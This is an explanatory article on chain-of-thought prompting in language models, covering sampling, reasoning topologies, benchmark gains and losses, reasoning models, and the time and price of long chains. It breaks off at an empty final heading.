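# Chain-of-thought prompting as linear step-by-step reasoning in language-model agents

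## Language models, agents and the shapes reasoning can take

Chain-of-thought prompting is a technique that gets a language model to write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before it gives an answer. A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a given piece of text continues. Asked for 17 × 24, a model can write "408" straight away, or it can first write that 17 × 20 is 340 and that 17 × 4 is 68, then add the two. The steps form a single sequence in which each step depends on all the steps before it. The technique does not make the model write alternative versions of a step and keep the best one.

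Other methods do that, but they have drawbacks. Comparing them with a single line of reasoning requires some knowledge of how a model produces text, and terms for the shapes reasoning can take.

### Text, one token at a time

Language models process text as tokens. Sharon (2026), in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, describes a token as an atomic unit of text, which can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a special symbol. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Sentences and reasoning steps are both sequences of tokens.

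The text that a user sends is the prompt, but the model usually reads more than that. *Demystifying Chains, Trees, and Graphs of Thoughts* (Besta, Memedi and colleagues, 2024) describes the full process. The company that runs the model may add its own standing instructions, documents from a search or the output of other programs. The prompt and these additions form the context, which is the text the model reads as it writes its reply. The reply is then added to the context, and the next exchange starts from there. The model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, normally stay fixed throughout, so an intermediate result can reach a later step of the reply only through the text already in the context.

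Writing is a loop. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, one token gets picked, that token goes onto the end of the text, and the computation runs again on the longer text until a stop token or a length limit ends it. If x[i] stands for the i-th token of a text x, the probability of the whole text, in the notation of Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, is

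p(x) = ∏ p(x[i] | x[1..i−1])

The symbol ∏ means "multiply together", and the bar means "given". A three-token text whose tokens had probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, each given the tokens before it, has a probability of 0.36. The part to the right of the bar is the important one, because it makes each new token depend on every earlier token, good or bad. The loop cannot delete tokens, so a model that has written something wrong can only add more text after it.

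### Sampling and temperature

The same prompt can lead to different chains of thought because of how each next token is picked. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a real set of next-token probabilities, evidently for the word after "I": "know" 49.75%, "have" 43.91%, "need" 3.18%, "'m" 2.47%, and some less likely candidates. Random sampling picks each candidate in proportion to its probability, so about half of all runs would continue with "know" and more than two in five with "have". Runs that pick different words then have different texts to continue.

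Temperature controls how random the draw is. The model first gives each token a raw score, the logit, and the token's probability is proportional to exp(logit/T), where T is the temperature. At T = 1, "know" is about 16 times as likely as "need". At T = 0.5 the ratio squares, to roughly 245, and at T = 2 it shrinks to about 4. As T approaches zero, the model always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. Many systems also exclude the least likely tokens before drawing, for instance by keeping only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to 95%.

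Some sampled tokens affect a chain of thought more than others. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-8B answer problems from a mathematics competition and measured the entropy at each of more than a million tokens. Qwen3-8B is a small reasoning model, which means it was trained to write a long chain of thought without being prompted for one. Such training usually uses reinforcement learning. Entropy, −∑ p log p over the candidate tokens, measures the model's uncertainty about the next token. It is zero when one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more candidates. At about half of the positions it was below 0.01, so the next token was practically certain. Only a fifth had an entropy above 0.672. Words such as "wait", "however" and "suppose" were typical there, and Wang and colleagues call these "forking tokens" because the reasoning can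 branch at them. Lowering the temperature only at the forking tokens reduced the model's scores much more than lowering it only at the other tokens.

The term "fork" slightly overstates the difference between the options. The choice between "know" and "have" scores above 0.9 on the same measure, easily high enough to count as a fork, but "I know" and "I have" may begin two versions of the same thought. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens are involved in planning. Most of the others vary the phrasing or a detail of the calculation without changing the overall approach.

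Some forks do change the result, though. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026) cut finished chains at ten places, five where entropy jumped most and five where it jumped least, and had the model rewrite everything after the cut 16 times. The share of distinct final answers among the rewrites was 0.63 at the large jumps, about 1.36 times the share at the small ones. The difference is real, if not enormous, and the final answers also varied a good deal when the cut came at a small jump.

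A single chain of thought is one of many that a model could produce. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that one chain is therefore not enough to understand a reasoning model's decision. They resampled chains from each sentence onward, 100 times per sentence in one set of tests, to see how the outcomes varied.

Setting the temperature to zero often fails to remove the variety, although in theory it should. For its September 2025 study *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the place of Feynman's birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The differences came from rounding. Computers add long lists of numbers with limited precision, so the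 order of addition affects the last digits, and on a shared server that order depends on how many other requests are running. Using routines that fix the order made all 1,000 texts identical but slowed generation.

The "know" and "have" figures come from such a case. In a second greedy run on the same question, Yuan and colleagues found "have" at 46.65% and "know" at 46.64%, so the model chose "have" instead. Over a long chain, the effects of such a change can grow. One small reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across 12 combinations of hardware and batch size, even with nominally deterministic decoding.

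### Test-time compute and agents

Test-time compute is the computation used when a model answers, rather than during training. Generating a longer chain of thought uses more of it, as does generating ten chains instead of one.

An agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions, such as running a command or sending a request to an app, and reads the results before choosing the next. One attempt at a task may take dozens of calls to the model. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, point out that a model can discard a flawed answer to a mathematics problem and try again, whereas an agent's actions may already have changed the environment. To give agents several alternatives, they had the model draft two or four plans at the start, pick one, and carry out only that one.

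### Thoughts and topologies

Researchers use the word "thought" for different things: a sentence in a worked solution, an equation, a plan for an essay, or a whole paragraph. Besta and colleagues cover them all with one definition, "a semantic unit of task resolution", meaning a step towards completing the task. Where one thought ends and the next begins is partly a matter of choice. As a practical rule, Yao and colleagues say a thought should be small enough for the model to produce several promising and varied versions of it, unlike a whole book, which is too big to write coherently in one go. It should also be big enough for someone to judge whether it helps, which a single token is not.

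A reasoning topology is a graph G = (V, E), where V is a set of thoughts and each edge in E runs from one thought to another that depends on it. Five shapes cover nearly all topologies in this field, and we can illustrate them with the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers, using each exactly once, to make 24. The example here uses 4, 9, 10 and 13.

A **direct answer** is a single node. The model writes (10 − 4) × (13 − 9) = 24 and stops.

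In a **chain**, each node has at most one child. For example, to make 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13, the model writes 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. It then writes 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6, and finally 4 × 6 = 24.

**Several independent chains** can start from the same question. The model generates each chain without using the others, and a rule then selects an answer. Self-consistency, the best-known version, selects the most common answer. This works when answers are short and easy to compare, like a number or a letter, and less well when a correct answer can take many forms.

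A **tree** can branch at any node. After 13 − 9 = 4, the model might propose both 10 − 4 = 6 and 4 + 4 = 8. The second leaves 8 and 10, which no single operation can turn into 24, so the search drops it and continues from the first. An evaluator decides which branches to drop, and it may be the model itself, a trained scorer or an ordinary program. Tree of Thoughts made this shape popular.

In a **general graph** a node can also have several parents, so branches can merge. The steps 13 − 9 = 4 and 10 − 4 = 6 use separate pairs of the puzzle's numbers, so two branches could work them out independently and a third thought could multiply the results. Sorting a long list by splitting it, sorting the pieces and merging them has the same form.

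In the last example, the chain and the merging graph contain the same three equations, though the diagrams can hide this. The chain puts two independent steps in an order that the puzzle doesn't require. A solution whose parts depend on one another in a complicated way can still be written as a line of text, as printed proofs are. But a linear decomposition leaves out the alternatives, because it keeps only one continuation at each step.

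The shapes also differ in how far the last thought is from the question and how many earlier thoughts can feed into it. Besta and colleagues call these latency and volume, and compare them for a fixed total of N thoughts that all take equally long. In one chain, both equal N. With k separate chains, both fall to N/k. In a tree where every node has k children, both are about log N to the base k. For 64 thoughts and k = 4, the values are 64, 16 and 3. The tree's paths are short, but each final thought builds on only a few earlier ones. A graph that branches and then merges keeps the path about as short as the tree's, and all N thoughts can still feed into the final one. The comparison does not measure the quality of the thoughts.

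### One reply or many calls

A topology can span a single reply or many calls to the model, and diagrams of the two can look the same. In ordinary chain of thought, the model writes all the steps in one reply, and the edges between them are implicit, with no record that step three follows from step two. A single reply can also contain a tree if the model writes out one attempt, labels it a dead end and starts another. The reply is still one sequence of tokens, and the failed attempt stays in the context for everything that follows.

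When the topology spans many model calls, an outside program stores the graph. In tree search, as Sharon describes it, the program stores the partial solutions, decides which one to extend and tracks progress. It calls the model, which has no memory between calls, to propose a next thought or rate a partial solution. Because the program assembles a new context for each call, it can leave out abandoned branches entirely. This takes more calls, in some schemes hundreds for one problem.

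Reasoning that takes many model calls can still be a single chain without branches. For example, a program can have the model split a question into sub-questions and then answer them in order, one call each, with all earlier answers in the context. An agent's run usually has this form too.

### When is one line enough?

A language model's possible replies to a prompt form a tree, with the prompt at the root and a branch for every possible next token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 possible ten-token thoughts. Most are gibberish, but no method explores more than a tiny fraction of the rest. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) classify methods by where in this tree they use test-time compute: extending one path, completing several paths and choosing among them at the end, or scoring unfinished paths and extending the promising ones.

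When a model follows a single path, only later text on that path can correct an early misconception. Choosing among completed paths requires a rule for identifying the right answer. Scoring unfinished paths saves effort when the scores are good, but as Hariri and colleagues note, once a search has cut every branch that leads to a correct answer, further computation cannot recover it.

Besta and colleagues judged that trees and graphs typically give better results than chains, but that chains generally need less computation. Much of the evidence for the better results comes from prompting experiments on older models, such as those Yao and colleagues ran on GPT-4 in May 2023. Reasoning models now write far longer chains and often recheck their own steps. It is therefore unclear again, for both single answers and agents, when one chain is enough and when branching would find something it misses.

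## How a chain-of-thought prompt works and which tasks gain from it

A chain-of-thought prompt changes only the text before the answer, not the model's weights or the loop that adds one token at a time. On some tasks this change turns mostly wrong answers into mostly right ones, while on others it makes no difference or makes the answers worse.

### One continuous text

Let x be the question, z₁ to zₙ the written steps, and y the answer. The model samples each step from

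p(zᵢ | x, z₁ … zᵢ₋₁)

and then samples the answer from

p(y | x, z₁ … zₙ)

These probabilities multiply just as token probabilities do, so the probability of the whole reply is

p(z₁ … zₙ, y | x) = p(y | x, z₁ … zₙ) · ∏ p(zᵢ | x, z₁ … zᵢ₋₁)

When n = 0, the model samples the answer directly from p(y | x). The labels z and y are a convenience for the reader, because the model writes one continuous text and samples the steps and the answer in the same way.

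Many chains can end in the same answer, so the probability of an answer y is a sum over all possible chains. Each term is the probability that the model writes that chain times the probability that it gives y after it.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, illustrate the method with a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. How many apples does it have now? When the prompt led the model to give only the answer, it wrote 27. When the prompt led it to write steps, the reply went roughly like this:

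| Part | Text the model writes | What this adds to the context |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ | The cafeteria had 23 apples. | The amount to start from |
| z₂ | It used 20, so 23 − 20 = 3. | A new number, 3, which is not in the question |
| z₃ | It bought 6 more, so 3 + 6 = 9. | The final amount, 9 |
| y | The answer is 9. | The same number, marked as the answer |

The first step picks out one of the three numbers as the starting point, without calculating anything. After the second step, the model needs only the 3 it has just written and the 6 apples still to come, not the 23 or the 20. The last line copies a result already written. Each of these predictions is easier than getting from the question to 9 in one go. Mistakes also carry over from one step to the next. If the second step had ended in 4, the third would probably have read 4 + 6 = 10.

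### Why the written steps help

To produce a token, a model passes the text through a fixed number of layers of calculation. A one-token answer therefore has to come out of a single pass, however many operations the question requires. Every token of a written step brings another pass through the network, and the result of the step stays in the context, where later passes can read it instead of working it out again. A problem with six operations in a row becomes six easier problems. (There are also formal proofs about what this kind of serial computation makes possible.)

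The extra passes alone are not enough to raise accuracy. Wei and colleagues tested this on LaMDA, a Google model, using GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. LaMDA solved 6.5% of the problems when it answered directly and 14.3% with a chain of thought. It solved 6.4% when it wrote a row of dots before the answer, which gave it more passes but no intermediate results, and 5.4% when it wrote only an equation first. On a set of simpler word problems, writing the equation first raised accuracy from 43.2% to 50.1%, and the full chain raised it to 57.9%. The sentences in the chain seem to help partly by turning a complicated story into an equation.

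The steps also have to come before the answer. When the answer came first, LaMDA solved 6.1%, about the same as with no steps at all. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a model answering first. Asked how much water a mixture of two drinks contains, Llama-3.1-8B, a small general-purpose model, opened its reply with "16 liters". It then worked out the correct answer, 15 liters, but kept calculating until it had confirmed the 16.

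Even a chain of thought that comes before the answer and names the right operations can be useless if it leaves out their results. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, trained a small model on solutions to equations such as −4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122. All the solutions listed the operations, such as subtracting 10 from both sides, but they differed in whether they wrote out the resulting equation after every operation, after every few, or never. Models trained on solutions that never wrote it out were no more accurate than a model trained to answer without any reasoning. Accuracy was highest when models wrote out the equation frequently, but this also made them more sensitive to wrong operations. When the researchers swapped in a random operation about a fifth of the time, the model that wrote the equation after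 every operation solved 333 problems correctly, compared with 473 for the model that never wrote it.

The same paper explains why a recently written result makes reasoning easier to learn. If the next token depends only on a short stretch of recent text, a model has to learn the transitions from one stretch to the next, and it can combine them into solutions it has never seen. Nadgir and colleagues prove that if there are |E| transitions, then on average at most |E|/ε randomly chosen training solutions are enough to include all the transitions needed for all but a fraction ε of the possible solutions. For ε = 0.05, that is 20 training solutions per transition, and the number of possible solutions can be vastly larger than the training set. In tests on artificial data, networks trained on as few as one in a hundred billion of the possible paths could reproduce more than 95% of them.

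Real chains have some of this structure too. Nadgir and colleagues restricted two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, to reading the prompt and a recent stretch of text less than a tenth as long as the average chain. The models kept at least 90% of their usual accuracy on GSM8K and 80% on competition mathematics, but only 65% on graduate-level science questions. Although every step in principle depends on all the earlier ones, the question and the latest results are usually enough, at least on school mathematics.

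### Worked examples, and the results of 2022

To elicit chains of thought, Wei and colleagues gave the model eight questions with written-out solutions, followed by the new question. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The written solution is that 2 cans of 3 make 6 balls, and 5 + 6 = 11. The examples in the direct-answer prompt gave only the final answer. Neither prompt contained an instruction to reason, and the model continued the pattern in the examples.

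The person who writes the examples sets the typical size and order of the steps, and the model adapts that pattern to the new problem. LaMDA's score on GSM8K varied with the examples. Sets written by three different people gave 14.3%, 15.5% and 17.6%, and a deliberately terse set gave 11.1%, all well above the 6.5% for direct answers. Other tasks were more sensitive to the choice of examples. In a puzzle about whether a coin is still heads up after several people may have flipped it, the score ranged from 71.4% to 99.6% depending on who wrote the examples. For reversing a list of five items, two of the researchers could not write examples that worked, and a third wrote some that worked perfectly.

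The main results show how much the technique depended on model size at the time. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K. Parameters are the model's weights. The GPT-3 sizes are presumed.

| Model | Parameters | Direct answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
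| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

PaLM's 56.9% beat the previous record of 55%, which had required training GPT-3 on such problems and adding a separate program to check its solutions. The small models wrote fluent chains of reasoning that made no sense. On a problem about how many 6-inch pieces can be cut from 4 feet of wire, the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM multiplied 4 by 6 and got 24, while the largest version first converted the 4 feet to 48 inches and got 8.

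The gain also depended on the number of steps in the problem. On word problems with a single operation, the largest PaLM model scored 94.1% with or without a chain of thought. On problems with several operations, a chain of thought raised its score from 42.2% to 94.7%.

These figures are out of date. Pushkin and colleagues tested three models from 2024 with only 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models solved between 67% and 89% of GSM8K problems without being given examples or asked to show steps. The size threshold seen in 2022 evidently depended a lot on how models were trained then.

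Wei and colleagues also read 50 of LaMDA's chains of thought that had reached the right answer, and nearly all were sound. In one exception, the model had to find how many of 36 penguins were left after a third went swimming and another third went into a cave. It worked out that each group had 12 penguins, then gave 12 as the number left over without subtracting anything, which happened to be correct. More generally, the written steps need not reflect the computation that produced the answer.

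### A phrase, a plan or a list of sub-questions

Worked examples take effort to write and have to suit the task. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, replaced them with one sentence, "Let's think step by step." This is called zero-shot prompting because the prompt contains no examples. The sentence goes at the start of the answer rather than in the question, so the model continues a reply that already introduces step-by-step reasoning. Kojima and colleagues then made a second call with the question, the sentence and the finished chain, followed by words such as "Therefore, the answer is", and took the answer from the continuation. With no examples to follow, the model alone determines the size and order of the steps.

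With a version of GPT-3, the sentence raised accuracy on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%, and on an easier set of arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7%. Eight worked examples did better, at 48.7% and 93.0%. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts, the sentence raised accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8%, but direct answers did almost as well, at 54.3%, when the researchers changed the wording that asked for the final answer. On commonsense questions, the sentence lowered accuracy slightly.

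Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, examined 100 arithmetic problems that GPT-3 attempted with the step-by-step sentence. It got 46 wrong: 27 because it misunderstood the problem, 12 because it left out a step, and 7 because it miscalculated. To prevent missing steps, the researchers replaced the sentence with an instruction to devise a plan first and then carry it out. The model still sets the size and order of the steps, but it does so before it starts calculating. The plan is then in the context while the model works, though nothing forces the model to follow it.

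Asking the model to make a plan raised average accuracy across six sets of arithmetic problems from 70.4% to 72.9%. A longer version, which also told the model to pick out the relevant quantities and calculate intermediate results carefully, reached 76.7%, close to the 77.6% reached with worked examples. The detailed instructions added more than the plan did, but telling the model to pick out the quantities without making a plan gave lower accuracy than the original sentence did.

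Least-to-most prompting gives the model less freedom in how it structures its reasoning. A first call has the model break the question into a list of simpler sub-questions, guided by worked examples of how to do so (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022, *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*). The model then answers the sub-questions one at a time, each in a new call that includes all the earlier sub-questions and their answers. The first call fixes the size and order of the parts, so the model can't skip or reorder them later, but it can still write steps as it likes within each part.

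One test was to join the last letters of a list of words. For "think, machine, learning", the model first solves "think, machine", which gives "ke", and then adds the "g" of "learning" to get "keg". The examples in the prompt had at most three words. On lists of four words, ordinary chain of thought scored 84.2% and least-to-most prompting 94.0%. On lists of twelve, the scores were 31.8% and 74.0%. More worked examples raised the score of ordinary chain of thought only to 38.4%. The difference was even larger on SCAN, a test in which the model translates commands such as "look thrice after jump" into a sequence of actions. When the test commands needed longer sequences, ordinary chain of thought scored 16.2% and least-to-most prompting 99.7%.

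These artificial tasks suit the method because they divide neatly into parts. The method also still follows a single chain. Most of the remaining errors in the last-letter task came from joining the letters. In one case the model had "dte" and should have added "w", but wrote "dte" again. The program has no alternative version to return to, so every later call would start from the wrong letters.

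### Mathematics and logic gain the most

By 2024 researchers were using chain of thought for nearly everything. To check whether this was justified, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, reviewed 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared chain of thought with direct answers, giving 1,218 comparisons. The average gain was 14.2 percentage points for symbolic tasks such as following an algorithm, 12.3 for mathematics and 6.9 for logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8% with chain of thought and 56.1% without.

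Sprague and colleagues' own experiments, with 14 models and 20 sets of questions, gave similar results. Gains on GSM8K reached as much as 66.9 points, while commonsense, language understanding and reading comprehension showed little or no gain. They define a symbolic problem as one that fits naturally into an agreed formal system. Working out 12 × 4 is symbolic, but asking where on a river someone could catch water in an upright cup is not, because no standard calculation leads to the answer, a waterfall.

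On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on dozens of subjects, up to 95% of the gain from chain of thought came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's reply. On the other questions, direct answers were almost as accurate. Counting equals signs in the reply partly selects for questions where the model did a calculation, but this still supports the conclusion that chain of thought helps mainly with calculation.

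Sprague and colleagues separated planning from execution to find out what the chain contributes. They had models turn word problems into short programs that served as plans. The model then answered straight from the plan, worked through it step by step, or handed it to a computer to run. On most tasks, the plan alone accounted for only part of the gain. Working through it gave much more, and running it on a computer was usually better still. So the chain mainly helps models carry out steps and keep track of the results, as the apples example also suggests.

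There are exceptions among questions designed to need several steps. Scores improved in 10 of the 14 models on StrategyQA, and in 6 on a set of murder mysteries and similar stories. But another set of questions that require linking several facts showed no overall improvement. Sprague and colleagues suspect that the individual steps also have to be hard enough to be worth writing down. They note that the comparison favors chain-of-thought prompting because it uses more computation than answering directly. The study mostly left out long-term planning.

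### How reasoning models absorbed the technique

In 2022 a model wrote steps because the prompt asked for them, and the result depended on the prompt's wording. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) describes the reasoning as gradually moving from the prompt into the model over the following years. Companies first added many step-by-step solutions to their training data. Pushkin and colleagues note that models trained this way write out steps without being asked. Companies then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a checker rewards the successful attempts, and training makes the choices in those attempts more likely. According to *Exstill* (2026), by the end of 2024 OpenAI had used this method to train its o1 models to write long chains of thought in which they try strategies and notice their own mistakes.

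The same formula applies to a reasoning model, which still writes z₁ to zₙ and then y as one text. But training, rather than the prompt, now mostly determines the size and order of the steps. Users can often choose how much the model reasons, and the settings for OpenAI's models range from "none" to "max". More reasoning can help considerably. *Exstill* reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's average over eight reasoning tests rose from 67.1% to 76.3% when the effort setting went from 25 to 100.

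Asking a model to reason should add little if it already does so. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, using GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 very difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They ran every question 25 times under each prompt condition, including one that told the model to answer directly and one that told it to think step by step.

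Among models without built-in reasoning, asking for steps raised average accuracy by 13.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o-mini's gain of 4.4% was not statistically significant. Replies took 35% to 600% longer, adding 5 to 15 seconds. Reasoning models benefited less, with gains of 2.9% for o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini and a loss of 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their replies took 20% to 80% longer, adding 10 to 20 seconds.

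The results were less favorable when Meincke and colleagues counted only the questions a model got right in all 25 attempts. On this measure, asking for steps lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's score by 17.2%, although it still raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 10.1%. Reasoning in steps can help with hard questions but cause occasional errors on easy ones, and one error in 25 attempts is enough to fail a question. A model that is right 98% of the time on a question has only about a 60% chance of getting it right 25 times in a row.

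Many of the models in the study wrote short chains of reasoning even when the prompt neither requested nor forbade them. The comparison therefore measures partly the gain from requesting reasoning and partly the loss from forbidding it.

Worked examples have lost more of their value than the sentence "Let's think step by step." When Pushkin and colleagues gave GSM8K problems to Mathstral, a small model trained for mathematics, it solved 83.8% with no extra prompt, at best 74.2% with human-written examples, and 86.1% with the sentence. For the general-purpose Llama model, the sentence raised the score by 14 points. Examples lowered Qwen2.5's score much less than Mathstral's, and some of the apparent drop came from the answer format. After one example, Qwen scored 3.0% when a program looked for the answer in a fixed format, but 86.9% when the researchers asked the model to state its answer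 separately. Pushkin and colleagues think that examples now mostly distract models by making them imitate an unfamiliar style. All three models date from 2024, so the test doesn't show how today's strongest models respond.

Newer studies usually turn a model's built-in reasoning on and off instead of changing the prompt. Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026), in *The Reasoning Tax*, compared results with and without reasoning for 27 model configurations, including versions of GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Their score divides the gain in percentage points by how many times more tokens the model writes. For GPT-5.2 at medium effort, it was 8.0 on competition mathematics, 3.3 on programming problems and 1.3 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They conclude that reasoning is worth the extra tokens when each step limits what the next can be, and much less so when a question depends on recalling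 facts. But a low score can also mean that the model already did well without reasoning.

More reasoning did not always help, even on hard questions. Going from high to maximum reasoning effort raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score by 2.4 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test across many subjects, but lowered its score by 1.7 points on GPQA Diamond.

### Tasks on which the chain lowers accuracy

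Some of the losses from chain of thought were predictable from psychology. People do worse at certain tasks when they put their thoughts into words, and Liu and colleagues tried such tasks on AI models in 2024. According to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), chain of thought made the models worse at recognizing faces, learning categories that have exceptions, and learning artificial grammars. In the grammar task, as *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the model sees sequences that follow hidden rules and has to judge whether new sequences fit. Chain of thought makes the model describe a pattern that is spread across many examples and may be easier to match than to put into words.

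Tests from 2026 have found mostly small losses on more everyday tasks. *PerSo* (2026) tested how well Qwen-3.5 models understand people in conversations where one person tries to persuade another. Reasoning helped most clearly with recognizing emotions, which the text often only hints at. It slightly hurt performance on beliefs, which people tend to state openly, with the largest model falling from 80.5% to 79.0%. On intentions, one of the three models fell from 73.75% to 66.5%. *Task Complexity Matters* (2026) reports a similar split in sentiment analysis. Reasoning improved results in 12 of 14 comparisons that involved telling many emotions apart, but it was much less reliable on product and film reviews.

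Working step by step does not always help, even on tasks that seem to suit it, such as logic problems and questions about the letters in a word or phrase. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), one Qwen model did better on letter tasks with reasoning turned off, particularly at recognizing palindromes, and a Gemma model did about equally well either way on the tasks it had nearly mastered. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found reasoning models ahead on four of six benchmarks, in some cases because they recovered from their mistakes more often, but models without built-in reasoning did better on LogiQA2, a test of logical reasoning.

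*OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) compared Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, mainly on simple questions, and found little evidence that reasoning significantly harmed accuracy. On simple questions, reasoning usually seems to delay the answer without changing it. The comparison may also make reasoning look better than it is. With reasoning off, the Qwen3 models did clearly worse on numerical questions than previous-generation Qwen models of similar or smaller size, so training them to reason may have weakened their direct answers.

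Chain-of-thought prompting can hurt an agent's performance when the agent reasons instead of acting. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases in which a coordinating model did worse with reasoning than without. In some, it did a calculation in its own text and got it wrong, while the version without reasoning sent the problem to a code tool and got it right. In others, it guessed early and searched for evidence of that guess, when a neutral search would have found the answer at once. Sometimes it reasoned that an online document was inaccessible and gave up without trying to open it.

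## Time and price of a single chain

Every step of a chain of thought takes time to write and costs money. Time and price both grow with the number of tokens, but rarely by the same factor, because a model processes the text it reads differently from the text it writes.

### Prefill and decode

A call to a model has two phases. In prefill, the model reads the input, and the hardware can process all the tokens in parallel because they are already known. In decode, the model writes the reply one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it.

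Reddi (2026), in *MLSYS·IM*, a tool for estimating the performance of AI hardware, gives a simple formula for each phase:

prefill time ≈ 2 × P × S / (F × η)

decode time per token ≈ W / BW

P is the number of parameters and S the number of input tokens. The 2 is there because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. F is the hardware's peak number of operations per second, and η is the share of that peak it reaches in practice. W is the number of bytes the hardware has to read from memory to produce a token, mostly the model's weights, and BW is the memory bandwidth in bytes per second.

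Reddi's example is a model with 70 billion parameters on two H100 GPUs. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 140 gigabytes. Each H100 reads 3.35 terabytes per second, so the two need 20.9 milliseconds to read the weights once, which gives a generation speed of about 48 tokens per second. Processing a 512-token prompt, called prefill, takes about 72 milliseconds, or about 7,000 tokens per second, which is about 148 times as fast as generation.

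The gap comes from how many operations the chip performs for each byte it reads. An H100 can do about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. In decode, the model writes one token at a time, and each two-byte parameter needs only two operations per token. That is about one operation per byte, so the arithmetic units are idle most of the time. In prefill, one read of the weights serves all 512 tokens, which is enough to keep the arithmetic units busy. Faster arithmetic therefore does not speed up decode. For a smaller model on an older GPU, Reddi calculates that 10% more memory bandwidth would cut the time per token by 8.8%, while 10% more computing power would not change it.

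These are lower limits. When Reddi adds software overheads and the traffic between the two GPUs, the estimate rises to 43 milliseconds per token. Published measurements are between 40 and 50. The hardware also rereads stored results for all earlier tokens, so the last tokens of a very long chain take somewhat longer than the first.

A server can generate a token for each of many users with a single read of the model's weights. This makes each token cheaper but doesn't speed up any one user's chain.

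### Working out the time and the price

Two formulas follow for a single reply:

latency ≈ time to first token + tokens written × time per token

price = input tokens × input rate + output tokens × output rate

The chain of thought counts as output towards both time and price, even if the user never sees it. Many applications show a reply while the model is still writing it, which makes the wait feel shorter. As Xu, Xie and colleagues point out in *Chain of Draft* (2025), this often doesn't help with a chain of thought, because the steps are not meant for the user.

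Claude Fable 5.1, for example, costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to the *Claude Fable 5.2* page of its developer, Anthropic. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measured a speed of 69 tokens per second and a wait of 2.27 seconds before the answer began. The table applies these figures to a 200-token question, answered directly in 5 tokens or with a 400-token chain that includes the answer.

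| | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 5 | 400 | 80 |
| Time to first token | 2.27 s | 2.27 s | 1 |
| Time spent writing | 0.07 s | 5.80 s | 80 |
| **Latency** | **2.34 s** | **8.07 s** | **3.4** |
| Price of input | 0.2 cents | 0.2 cents | 1 |
| Price of output | 0.025 cents | 2 cents | 80 |
| **Price** | **0.225 cents** | **2.2 cents** | **9.8** |

The times are rough because the speed comes from the model's highest effort setting and the initial wait from its lowest. The extra 5.7 seconds are near the low end of the 5-to-15-second range that Meincke and colleagues measured for older models. Fable 5.2, the newer version, costs $8 and $40 per million tokens, which would lower both prices in the example by a fifth and leave their ratio unchanged.

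Rates can depend on the length of the request. Epoch AI, a research organization, notes that OpenAI charges twice its usual input rate and 1.5 times its usual output rate for requests with more than 272,000 input tokens. Anthropic charges the same rates at any length.

### Why the two multipliers differ

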